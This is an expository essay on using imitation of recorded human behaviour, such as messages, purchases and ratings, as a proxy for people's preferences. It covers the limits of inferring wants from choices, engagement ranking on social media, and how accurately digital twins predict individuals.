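# Imitation of Recorded Human Behaviour as a Proxy for Human Preferences

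## Recorded behaviour, imitation and three meanings of preference

Recorded behaviour is the record of what people have said and done, such as their messages, purchases, survey answers, ratings and filmed driving. Developers can train a model on this record to predict what the same people would say or do next. When they use the prediction as the model's output, the method is called imitation. Companies and researchers have begun to use such predictions in place of the people themselves. They assume that an accurate prediction of what someone would say also roughly describes what that person wants.

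In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist named Ines has let a company train a model on eight years of her emails and messages. A hospital in another city offers her a job as head of its pharmacy. Someone asks the model whether she would accept, and it returns a 70 per cent chance that she would decline.

The importance of that figure depends on how the model is used. If Ines's sister only wants to know what Ines will say, the model is predicting her answer, and anyone can check the prediction next week. If Ines cannot be reached before the offer lapses at noon and the model writes back to decline, it is acting in her place. Nobody will ever learn what she would have written, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the model has turned down a job she would have taken. A model can also judge on her behalf, either by scoring two hundred vacancies as she would and sending her the best five,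 or by providing scores to train another system that hunts for jobs. An error in the scoring is harder to notice, because Ines never sees the vacancies it removed.

There are similar examples in business. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a service that builds a digital version of a job seeker from a résumé, work samples and similar documents, so that recruiters can question it before they meet the candidate. *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his interviews, public writing and internal communications, and opened it to more than 1,000 employees who would otherwise wait for a meeting with him. The same article reports that Lou Shipley, who teaches over 500 students a year at Harvard Business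 School, offered his double for student meetings but found that the students wanted to meet Shipley himself, so a stand-in can fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

Whether a stand-in should copy the person at all is a separate choice. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish proxy agents, which replicate their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes the developer sets or tightly limits to get good results. If Ines is timid about new jobs, a proxy will act with the same caution on her behalf, while a tool might urge her to go to the interview.

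### What the records leave out

Clatterbuck and colleagues say a good record of someone's choices would cover many kinds of circumstances, include rejected options as well as chosen ones, and not be biased towards decisions that turned out well, but few real records come close to meeting these criteria.

Text is the most plentiful kind of recorded behaviour, but its main defect is that people adapt what they write to the reader. Ines may be cheerful about her job to her manager and scathing about it to her brother. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026) describes a system that accounts for this when predicting email replies by estimating an author's wording separately for each correspondent. Thoughts that Ines never sent to anyone are missing from the record.

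Clicks and purchases record choices on which people spent time or money, but usually not the alternatives they weighed or their reasons. Demonstrations, in which a person performs a task while sensors record it, capture skilled action in detail but omit the background knowledge behind it. Survey answers can cover offers the respondent has never received, but people misremember what they did and shade their answers to look better to the questioner or to themselves. Pairwise ratings only require a person to say which of two options is better, so someone who could not describe the music she likes can still compare two songs. But her answer does not show how much better one option is or whether she would accept either, and, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, people find the comparison hard when the options are close in quality.

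### How training by imitation works

The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning. *Learning from imitation*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, illustrates it with a driver. Cameras and other sensors record the situation around the car at each moment, and the car records what the driver does with the wheel and gears. From these pairs of situations and actions, a model learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. The procedure copies the driver's behaviour as closely as it can, whatever the driver was trying to achieve.

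For Ines, suppose the record contains ten occasions on which someone offered her a new post or duty: a secondment, a committee seat, a weekend contract. She declined seven and accepted three. A model that cannot tell these offers apart can only give one probability of declining, and training has to find a good one. It does so with a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. For each recorded action, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that action. Had the model given it probability 1, the penalty would be zero. As the probability approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Averaged over the record, with p for how often Ines took each action and q for the model's probabilities, the loss is:

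cross-entropy(p, q) = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

The table gives the result for four possible models.

| Model's probability of "decline" | Model's probability of "accept" | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The lowest loss belongs to the model whose probabilities equal her frequencies. Even that model pays 0.611, because Ines does not always do the same thing. The excess over this floor is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

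KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The floor depends only on Ines, so a model that lowers its cross-entropy lowers its KL divergence by the same amount. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, states the general result that minimising the expected KL divergence from an expert is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the expert's recorded actions.

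A richer description of the situation can lower the floor on the loss. If the three offers that Ines accepted were all in her own city, a model with access to the location could separate them from the rest, and its forecast that she would accept the distant job would fall well below 30 per cent. Matching her frequencies is also a poor way to guess her next choice. A model that picks "decline" at random seven times in ten will agree with her on a new offer of the same kind 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always declines will agree 70 per cent of the time. The loss determines the probabilities, but somebody must still decide how a stand-in for Ines should turn them into actions.

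### Language models and other copies of people

Next-word prediction, the basic training of a language model, is this procedure applied to text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss is equivalent to the standard objective for training language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which the model should give a high probability to "jumps". A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 10.37 for every token. The penalty for a whole text is the sum over its tokens.

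That sum matters to anyone who uses a language model to predict decisions. Suppose a single token in a forty-token reply from Ines settles whether she takes the job. Raising the model's probability for that token from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the loss by about 0.85. Raising its probability for each of the other thirty-nine from 0.50 to 0.52 lowers the loss by about 1.5. Predicting her greetings and turns of phrase slightly better therefore lowers the loss more than reversing the forecast of her decision, the one thing her sister wanted to know.

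Researchers who predict personal messages face the same difficulty when they score the results. Hong and Li tested their system on 216 emails from eight employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose correspondence became public. On average, it beat two simpler methods on measures of shared wording, similar meaning and style, but none of these measures directly tests whether the predicted reply expresses the same decision as the real one. Ding and Ito (2025), in *YNTP-100*, more deliberately separate substance (what to say) from style (how to say it). They had 100 people talk with AI-driven characters over five days, gave models the first four days of conversation, and compared the predicted replies for the fifth with the real ones on both counts. Their measures of substance still rely on similarity between texts, which can be high even when the decisions are opposite, as with "I'll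 take it" and "I won't take it".

Imitation can also become less accurate over longer sequences, because a language model continues from its own output and a small early slip puts it in situations that the person's record does not cover. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error in whole sequences need not grow with their length if the model is flexible enough to represent the person's true policy. If it is not, training can select a model whose squared distance from that policy is of the order of ε² times the number of steps, even when some available model lies within a squared distance of ε². Such growth would matter more in negotiating a job contract, which is a long sequence, than in giving a single answer about the offer.

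Imitation also long predates chatbots and is used much more widely. Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?* that it was already a dominant way to train machine learning systems, though few researchers described their work in those terms. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) supports this comparison mathematically, showing that the behavioural cloning loss is an ordinary classification loss when the set of actions is fixed.

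The main exception Christiano named was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely. The system needs a way to score its own actions, but no record of what a person did. In 2016 that set reinforcement learning apart from most of the field. Today's assistants are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. According to a textbook by NiuTrans, a language-processing group, the usual order is next-token training on vast amounts of text, then supervised fine-tuning, which is more imitation on chosen examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that last stage the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons or ratings to score another model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*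 (the RLHF Book) also describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from checking the answer, for tasks where a check is possible.

The order does not always hold. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text. The model reasons about what comes next and is rewarded for agreeing with the passage that actually follows. Since a person wrote that passage, the target is the same as in imitation, even though the training method differs.

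### Three things "prefer" can mean

Suppose Ines has refused every job offer that would have taken her out of her city. Her choices suggest that she wants to stay where she is, in the job she has. That is her revealed preference, an idea that *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) credits to Samuelson's work of 1938. In a careers survey, however, she writes that she wants to run a pharmacy and would move to do it. That is her stated preference. She does not know that the new job consists mostly of budgeting, which she hates, or that her present hospital would give her a senior post if she asked. With accurate beliefs and a quiet week to think, she would turn down the offer and ask for the promotion. That is her informed preference, which neither her past choices nor her survey answer indicates.

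Each of the three could plausibly be what Ines wants, and each has a known weakness. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, objects that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually meet, which leaves out emergencies and other rare events. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They adapt to their circumstances too, so someone with few opportunities may learn to want little. Ines's refusals might show that she is content or that she has stopped expecting anything better. Inferring a reward function, a numerical score that represents what she wants, from her choices requires further assumptions about how she chooses.

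Stated preferences avoid some of this, since Ines can state a wish she has never been able to act on. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that they lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers. They can also shift with the wording of the question. Informed preferences correct for missing facts and poor reasoning, but in Gabriel's account someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. A fully informed person can also still have malicious or self-destructive aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a related notion, "deep" preferences, which are those that would best satisfy a person's deepest values and commitments, but set it aside because it is the hardest to elicit.

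Some philosophers would not aim for preferences in any of the three senses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone but a poor final target. On that view, a model that predicts Ines's preferences is predicting something that is itself only a proxy for what matters to her.

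In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the agent received only the choices, and another received only the instructions. On 13 new pairs, the agent with the choices matched what people picked 74 per cent of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71 per cent. With just two past choices, the agent did as well as it did with the written instructions. Much of the difference came from the difficulty of writing instructions, since those an AI composed in the same setting worked about as well as the choices. When participants had to pick which agent should act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

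That experiment measured both agents against revealed preference, because it scored them on how well they predicted what people went on to choose. Some of the lottery pairs were included because they tempt people into inconsistent choices, and an agent got credit for predicting the inconsistency. The experiment did not test whether people would have stood by their choices after an hour's thought.

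The same holds for imitation in general. A model predicts the kind of behaviour it was trained on, whether that is Ines's choices or her survey answers. No archive records the decisions she would have made with all the facts and enough time, so a model can copy such decisions only where her ordinary ones happened to be well informed. The recorded pairs of situation and action also don't contain her cognitive algorithm, the step-by-step mental procedure that produced her choices and might produce better ones from better facts. When a model predicts a person well, we therefore still need to ask whether it has predicted what she would choose, what she would say she wants, or what she would want if she knew more.

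## When a choice shows what the chooser wants

Every working day for a year, the hospital canteen has offered Ines chocolate cake and salad at the same price, and she has taken the cake. Most people would usually infer from her receipts that she prefers cake. This assumes that she knew about both dishes, had true beliefs about them, chose freely, and made no mistake in acting on what she wanted. The receipts could be the same even if any of these assumptions were false.

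### How each premise can fail

Ines might not know about the salad, because it is on a second counter behind a pillar. Search engines have the same problem on a large scale. Many people stop reading early, so they click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would serve them better. A click on the first result is therefore no evidence against the ninth if the reader never saw it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) reports that researchers measured this "position bias" by tracking readers' eyes, and that search rankings improved once they allowed for it.

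She might also believe, wrongly, that the salad contains walnuts, which make her ill. Her choices then show how she ranks cake against a salad that would make her ill, not against the salad on the counter. A belief we don't know about can even reverse the inference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker player, Alice, whose full house beats anything Bob could hold except four tens. She calls his bet instead of folding. If Alice wants the money, and judges from the odds that Bob probably lacks the tens, calling is the right move. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the tens, calling is also right. To tell these opposite aims apart, an observer would have to know what Alice believed about Bob's cards, or watch her play a hand in which she knew them.

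A longer record doesn't separate wants from beliefs by itself. Economists often assume that people choose better options more often, in a fixed mathematical relation, so that frequencies reveal values. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the relation for any two actions a and a′ is:

ln [π(a) / π(a′)] = Q(a) − Q(a′)

Here π(a) is the probability of an action, and Q(a) is the total value the person expects from it, including later consequences. Ines declined seven of her ten offers of new duties, so on this assumption her Q for declining was higher than her Q for accepting by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. She may dislike new duties, or she may believe they lead to trouble later. The paper reports that choices alone cannot identify both rewards and beliefs without further restrictions. Researchers therefore assume one of the two and infer the other. A player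 who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then infer the player's beliefs from the serves.

A choice does not reliably show what the chooser wants if somebody has arranged for it to come out a certain way. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the products, and infers that they really like those products. They propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. Oddly, as they point out, this definition also counts a system as overriding her preferences if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational. Applying the definition also requires knowing what she wants, so it cannot help us find out.

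Finally, Ines may resolve each morning to have salad and give in when she sees the cake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a similar case, in which a party guest empties a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will take it away. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour refills the bowl. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, so the host can't simply discount everything that guests eat. Experts slip too, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A model trained to predict radiologists' readings learns from those made by tired doctors along with the rest, and its training data usually don't record how long the doctor had been working.

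### A policy as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann put all these failures into one framework. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, with all the person's reasoning, ignorance and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so collecting more data cannot help.

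A person's policy alone does not narrow down which reward function they have. The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy in question.

The canteen example has one situation and two actions, and Ines's policy is to take the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The table shows these pairs for Ines's policy, and the last row adds an account of the kind her friends might give, with made-up scores.

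| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner picks | What a helper maximising this reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Salad |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Weak-willed | 0.2 | 0.6 | Aims for the highest reward but gives in to sweet food in sight | Salad |

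The greedy planner takes argmax R(s, a), the action a with the highest reward in situation s, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever Ines does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function, and the two signs cancel. Ines never makes a mistake on the greedy and indifferent accounts, but she makes one at every meal on the anti-greedy account. All four rows predict cake at every future lunch, so observing more lunches cannot distinguish them, but a helper would bring her different food depending on which row it acted on.

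How badly could such a helper do? The measure is regret, the difference between the value of the best possible policy under the true reward function and the value of the policy the helper follows. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the helper might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

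Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits Ines's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum regret possible for any policy under any reward function. In the canteen, the worst outcome is bringing a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a regret of 2. A helper that always brings cake risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. The bound covers every conceivable reward function, however strange, and does not show that a large loss is likely. But to call a reward function strange, the helper needs some view about which ones people tend to have, which it did not get from Ines's behaviour.

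### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists face a milder version of this problem when several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't pick out the right pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits Ines produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, because each takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy. The greedy planner, for instance, is little more than a loop that compares the available actions. Similarly, negating both parts of the true pair, whatever it is, gives another pair that produces the same behaviour and is about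 equally simple, but has the opposite reward function. Both results assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly, since someone could rig a language to make any chosen pair short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers shift people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair for these buyers would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, details that the degenerate pairs leave out.

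The conjecture is the weakest part of the case. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so a complicated account of wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. Philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method for extracting preferences from behaviour, but physicists have not finished their theory either, and few of them see that as a flaw in Occam's razor. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, a strict rule of taking the shortest would reject the degenerate pairs, even though they would be only slightly longer.

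The result about opposite rewards is harder to avoid. Suppose the pair with its signs reversed needs a program five bits longer, and we halve a pair's probability for each extra bit, as a standard simplicity rule does. The reversed pair is then one thirty-second as probable as the true pair, which is high for the hypothesis that Ines hates everything she chooses. In a different programming language, the reversed pair might be shorter. Both pairs predict the same choices, but a helper that maximises the reward function will bring cake under one and salad under the other. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that most arguments for radical scepticism, such as Descartes's demon, turn out not to matter in practice, whereas a mistake about human preferences could matter a great deal when an AI system acts on them.

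### Building in people's judgements of what counts as a mistake

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs a normative assumption, a premise about the reward function or the planner that the observer cannot get from observation. They connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is.

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Ines's colleagues readily believe that she likes cake and that she is trying to give it up. *Normative assumptions regret*, another LessWrong post, observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people agree even though their observations fit every reward function, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. A designer could try to find those assumptions and build them in.

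*Normative assumptions regret* uses expressions of regret as evidence of what a person wants. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says "I'm happy with my gift" after the sword and the opposite after the phone. If we assume that expressed regret is informative, the person values the sword more. Even under that assumption, the person might want the sword, also want to lie about it, and fail at lying. Watching whether the person tries to get the sword in later rounds makes this explanation less plausible. But people also thank their relatives for presents they dislike, so the assumption holds only in some settings, and somebody has to specify which. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple assumption can still single out a highly complex reward function, much as a shelf mark can identify a long book.

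Most existing methods for inferring rewards make a normative assumption, usually that people are rational apart from random noise. This assumption rules out the anti-greedy planner. It also implies that someone who takes cake on 250 days out of 250 must love cake, because otherwise random errors would have led them to decline it on some days. Some researchers model particular biases instead. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a weaker assumption than noisy rationality about a person who is still learning.

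Shared judgement is also no help where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A designer can safely treat anchoring as an error, but it is much less clear whether Ines's caution about new jobs is one, since one friend may call it timidity and another good sense.

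### What imitation gains and loses

An imitator of Ines needs only her policy. It doesn't have to choose a row of the table, because every row predicts the same lunch, and it can order cake for her without a theory of why she eats it. A reward learner that settled on the anti-greedy row would confidently bring her the opposite of what she takes at every meal. An imitator that predicts her well can't make that error. The regret bound covers every policy, including the imitator's, but if Ines's own choices serve her tolerably well, a copy of them will serve her about as well.

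A model trained to imitate people's choices cannot distinguish a mistake from a preference. Suppose Ines and her colleague Tomás have identical receipts showing that they buy cake at lunch. Tomás loves cake and has no wish to give it up, but Ines would choose salad if she ordered a week ahead. Two models trained on their receipts will be identical, so if asked to order lunch for next week, both will order cake, which will please Tomás but is not what Ines would have chosen. More receipts like these will only make the models more confident in ordering cake.

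Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, in which the goal is to infer a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's real opinion, from data that contain only behaviour. They use "preference" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which is close to informed preference but does not require better facts. They give the example of a "smart" pantry that restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. It reliably restocks the milk, but it also replaces the owner's small bags of Doritos with ever larger ones, even though he had bought the small bags as a compromise with himself.

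Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest first comparing different kinds of behaviour. Clicking takes less thought than reading an article to the end, so a post with many clicks but few complete readings is suspect. A company can also survey a small sample of people about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the relation to similar people it hasn't surveyed. If the survey showed that 50-year-olds regret their crisps and teenage athletes don't, a company stocking pantries could serve both groups better. This only works if the relation is stable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that no formal method yet combines psychology and machine learning as they propose.

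Armstrong and Mindermann write that researchers usually prefer to learn a reward function when the system has to outperform people, work in new surroundings or be open to inspection. An imitator trained on Ines's lunches has little basis for predicting her choice if the canteen replaces both dishes with soup and fruit. Given the information that she wanted to eat less sugar, it could make a good guess.

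### Engagement and stated wants on social media

Social media companies have tested on an enormous scale whether behaviour shows what people want. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show those first. The companies are using predicted behaviour as a guide to what the user wants, although the algorithms do not act as she would.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show how this can harm users even if the company cares only about their welfare. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability p, however, an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the considered self can leave. Let v be the average value of a wanted item and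 W the value of the time that each item takes. An average session then contains 1/(1 − q) wanted items and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, and the net benefit to the considered self is:

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table works this out for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
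| More satisfying (q = 0.83) | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| More compulsive (p = 0.67) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More compulsive still (p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

More satisfying content and more compulsive content both lengthen the session from six items to seven, so a company that measures session length will count them as equal improvements. But the more satisfying content raises the benefit to the user, while the more compulsive content cuts it by two thirds. In the last row, a considered self that foresees the outcome never opens the app, and engagement drops from its peak to zero. The model treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption that many people who have deleted an app would accept.

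Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

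Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So engagement was only a weak indicator of what users said they wanted in general, and a misleading one for political tweets.

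Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the algorithm's feed, but most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the other side barely changed. A quick answer to a survey question is not the same as an informed preference, and participants may partly have been choosing tweets from people who agreed with them. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it.

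An earlier audit of Facebook, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan summarise, found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. The users said they valued both groups' posts equally. The feature that suggests new friends, where people choose more slowly, did not show the same bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike the racial and religious bias in the Facebook study. If so, slower choices would correct for some biases but not others.

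The most recent field study suggests that people's choices of whom to follow partly reflect their values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. Among those posts, the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' stated values, at −0.150.

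Likes and reposts agreed with users' stated values, but replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values (−0.070). People often reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more such posts could produce the mismatch. The study did not test that mechanism causally, and its data on personal engagement came from only 149 participants. In a replication, the mismatch persisted for Democrats but became a slight match for Republicans.

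### From what people do to what a machine ought to do

Another objection is that a machine that imitates people would share their moral failings, even if their behaviour revealed their wants perfectly. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish mimetic alignment, which copies what people do, say or prefer, from anchored alignment, which ties a machine's conduct to values that matter in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except in cases that moral philosophers recognise, such as lying to a would-be murderer.

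They argue that mimetic alignment commits the naturalistic fallacy, which in the version they use means drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. "Few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical" is plainly a bad argument, and they think a machine that learns how to behave by observation relies on the same step. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Many of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon began sending similar ones. An experimental robot wheelchair did better, learning to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but only because its designers had picked well-behaved ones.

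A defender of imitation can repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues grant that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise. People cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to adopt all the values they see in others, since they know they will see bad conduct as well as good.

Those answers are strong against a machine that copies the public at large, as Tay did, but weaker against a stand-in for one person. Ines may well want a model that answers her email to share her values, even if she would not want it to share her brother's. But she would want it to leave out her lapses, so the designer would need a way to tell which of her actions were lapses. A better premise is that the stand-in ought to do what Ines would endorse on reflection. That avoids the fallacy, but the designer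 has to find out what she would endorse, and her receipts don't show it.

Anchored alignment also has to get its anchors from somewhere, and this is difficult. Kim and colleagues discuss one project that trains a system on the moral intuitions of professional ethicists. They object that intuitions shift with irrelevant details, and that ethicists' intuitions differ little from anyone else's. Another project adds up people's votes on what a self-driving car should do in an emergency and treats the winning option as right. Kim and colleagues respond that a majority can choose wrongly, as when a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

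They favour a hybrid, in which ethical principles come from argument and facts come from imitation. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch from a shop because he can get away with it violates this principle, because if everyone did it, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it. A driver who pushes into moving traffic without waiting for a gap satisfies the principle in places where other drivers expect it and make room, because traffic keeps flowing even though everyone does it. A model trained on recorded driving could show whether drivers in a given city make room, and the principle would then determine whether pushing in is acceptable there.

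## How accurately models predict particular people

A stand-in is useful to Ines only if it predicts her well, whether or not it ought to copy her. Most tests of this use digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Published scores range from 88 per cent accuracy to a correlation of only 0.20. Both figures come from twins of the same group of people, and much of the difference comes from how researchers score the predictions.

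### Scoring a prediction

Suppose Ines and three colleagues rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A model with no information about the four people predicts the same three ratings for each of them.

| | "We need more staff" | "The canteen should stop selling cake" | "I enjoy night shifts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Tomás | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Marta | 7 | 3 | 3 |
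| Karl | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Model, for all four | 6 | 4 | 2 |

On rating scales, accuracy usually means one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. A model that is always wrong by one point on a scale with a range of six scores 0.83, though ratings picked at random would score 0.63. The same model scores zero on a stricter measure that counts only exact matches.

People do not repeat their own answers exactly. If the four rated the statements again two weeks later and their new ratings differed from the old ones by 0.6 points on average, their retest accuracy would be 0.90. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this figure, on the grounds that a model should not be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Our model's relative accuracy would then be 93 per cent.

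Correlation can also mislead. Across questions, the model's ratings correlate with Ines's at 0.98 and with each of the others' at 0.87, because the model correctly predicts that everybody wants more staff and nobody much likes nights. Across people, the correlation for any one statement counts as zero, because the model gives all four the same rating and so doesn't predict who agrees more. The model also fails to match the distribution of answers, because the rating it gives everyone is the correct average but not one that any of them chose.

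### Twins from interviews and questionnaires

The best-known digital twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers put each person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person.

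An early analysis found that the twins matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that this is a ratio, not a rate of agreement, and that twins given only demographic facts reached about 70 per cent on the same scale. A revised analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gives the rates of exact agreement, from which the last column is calculated.

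| Source of the predicted answer | Exact matches | Share of retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 44% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
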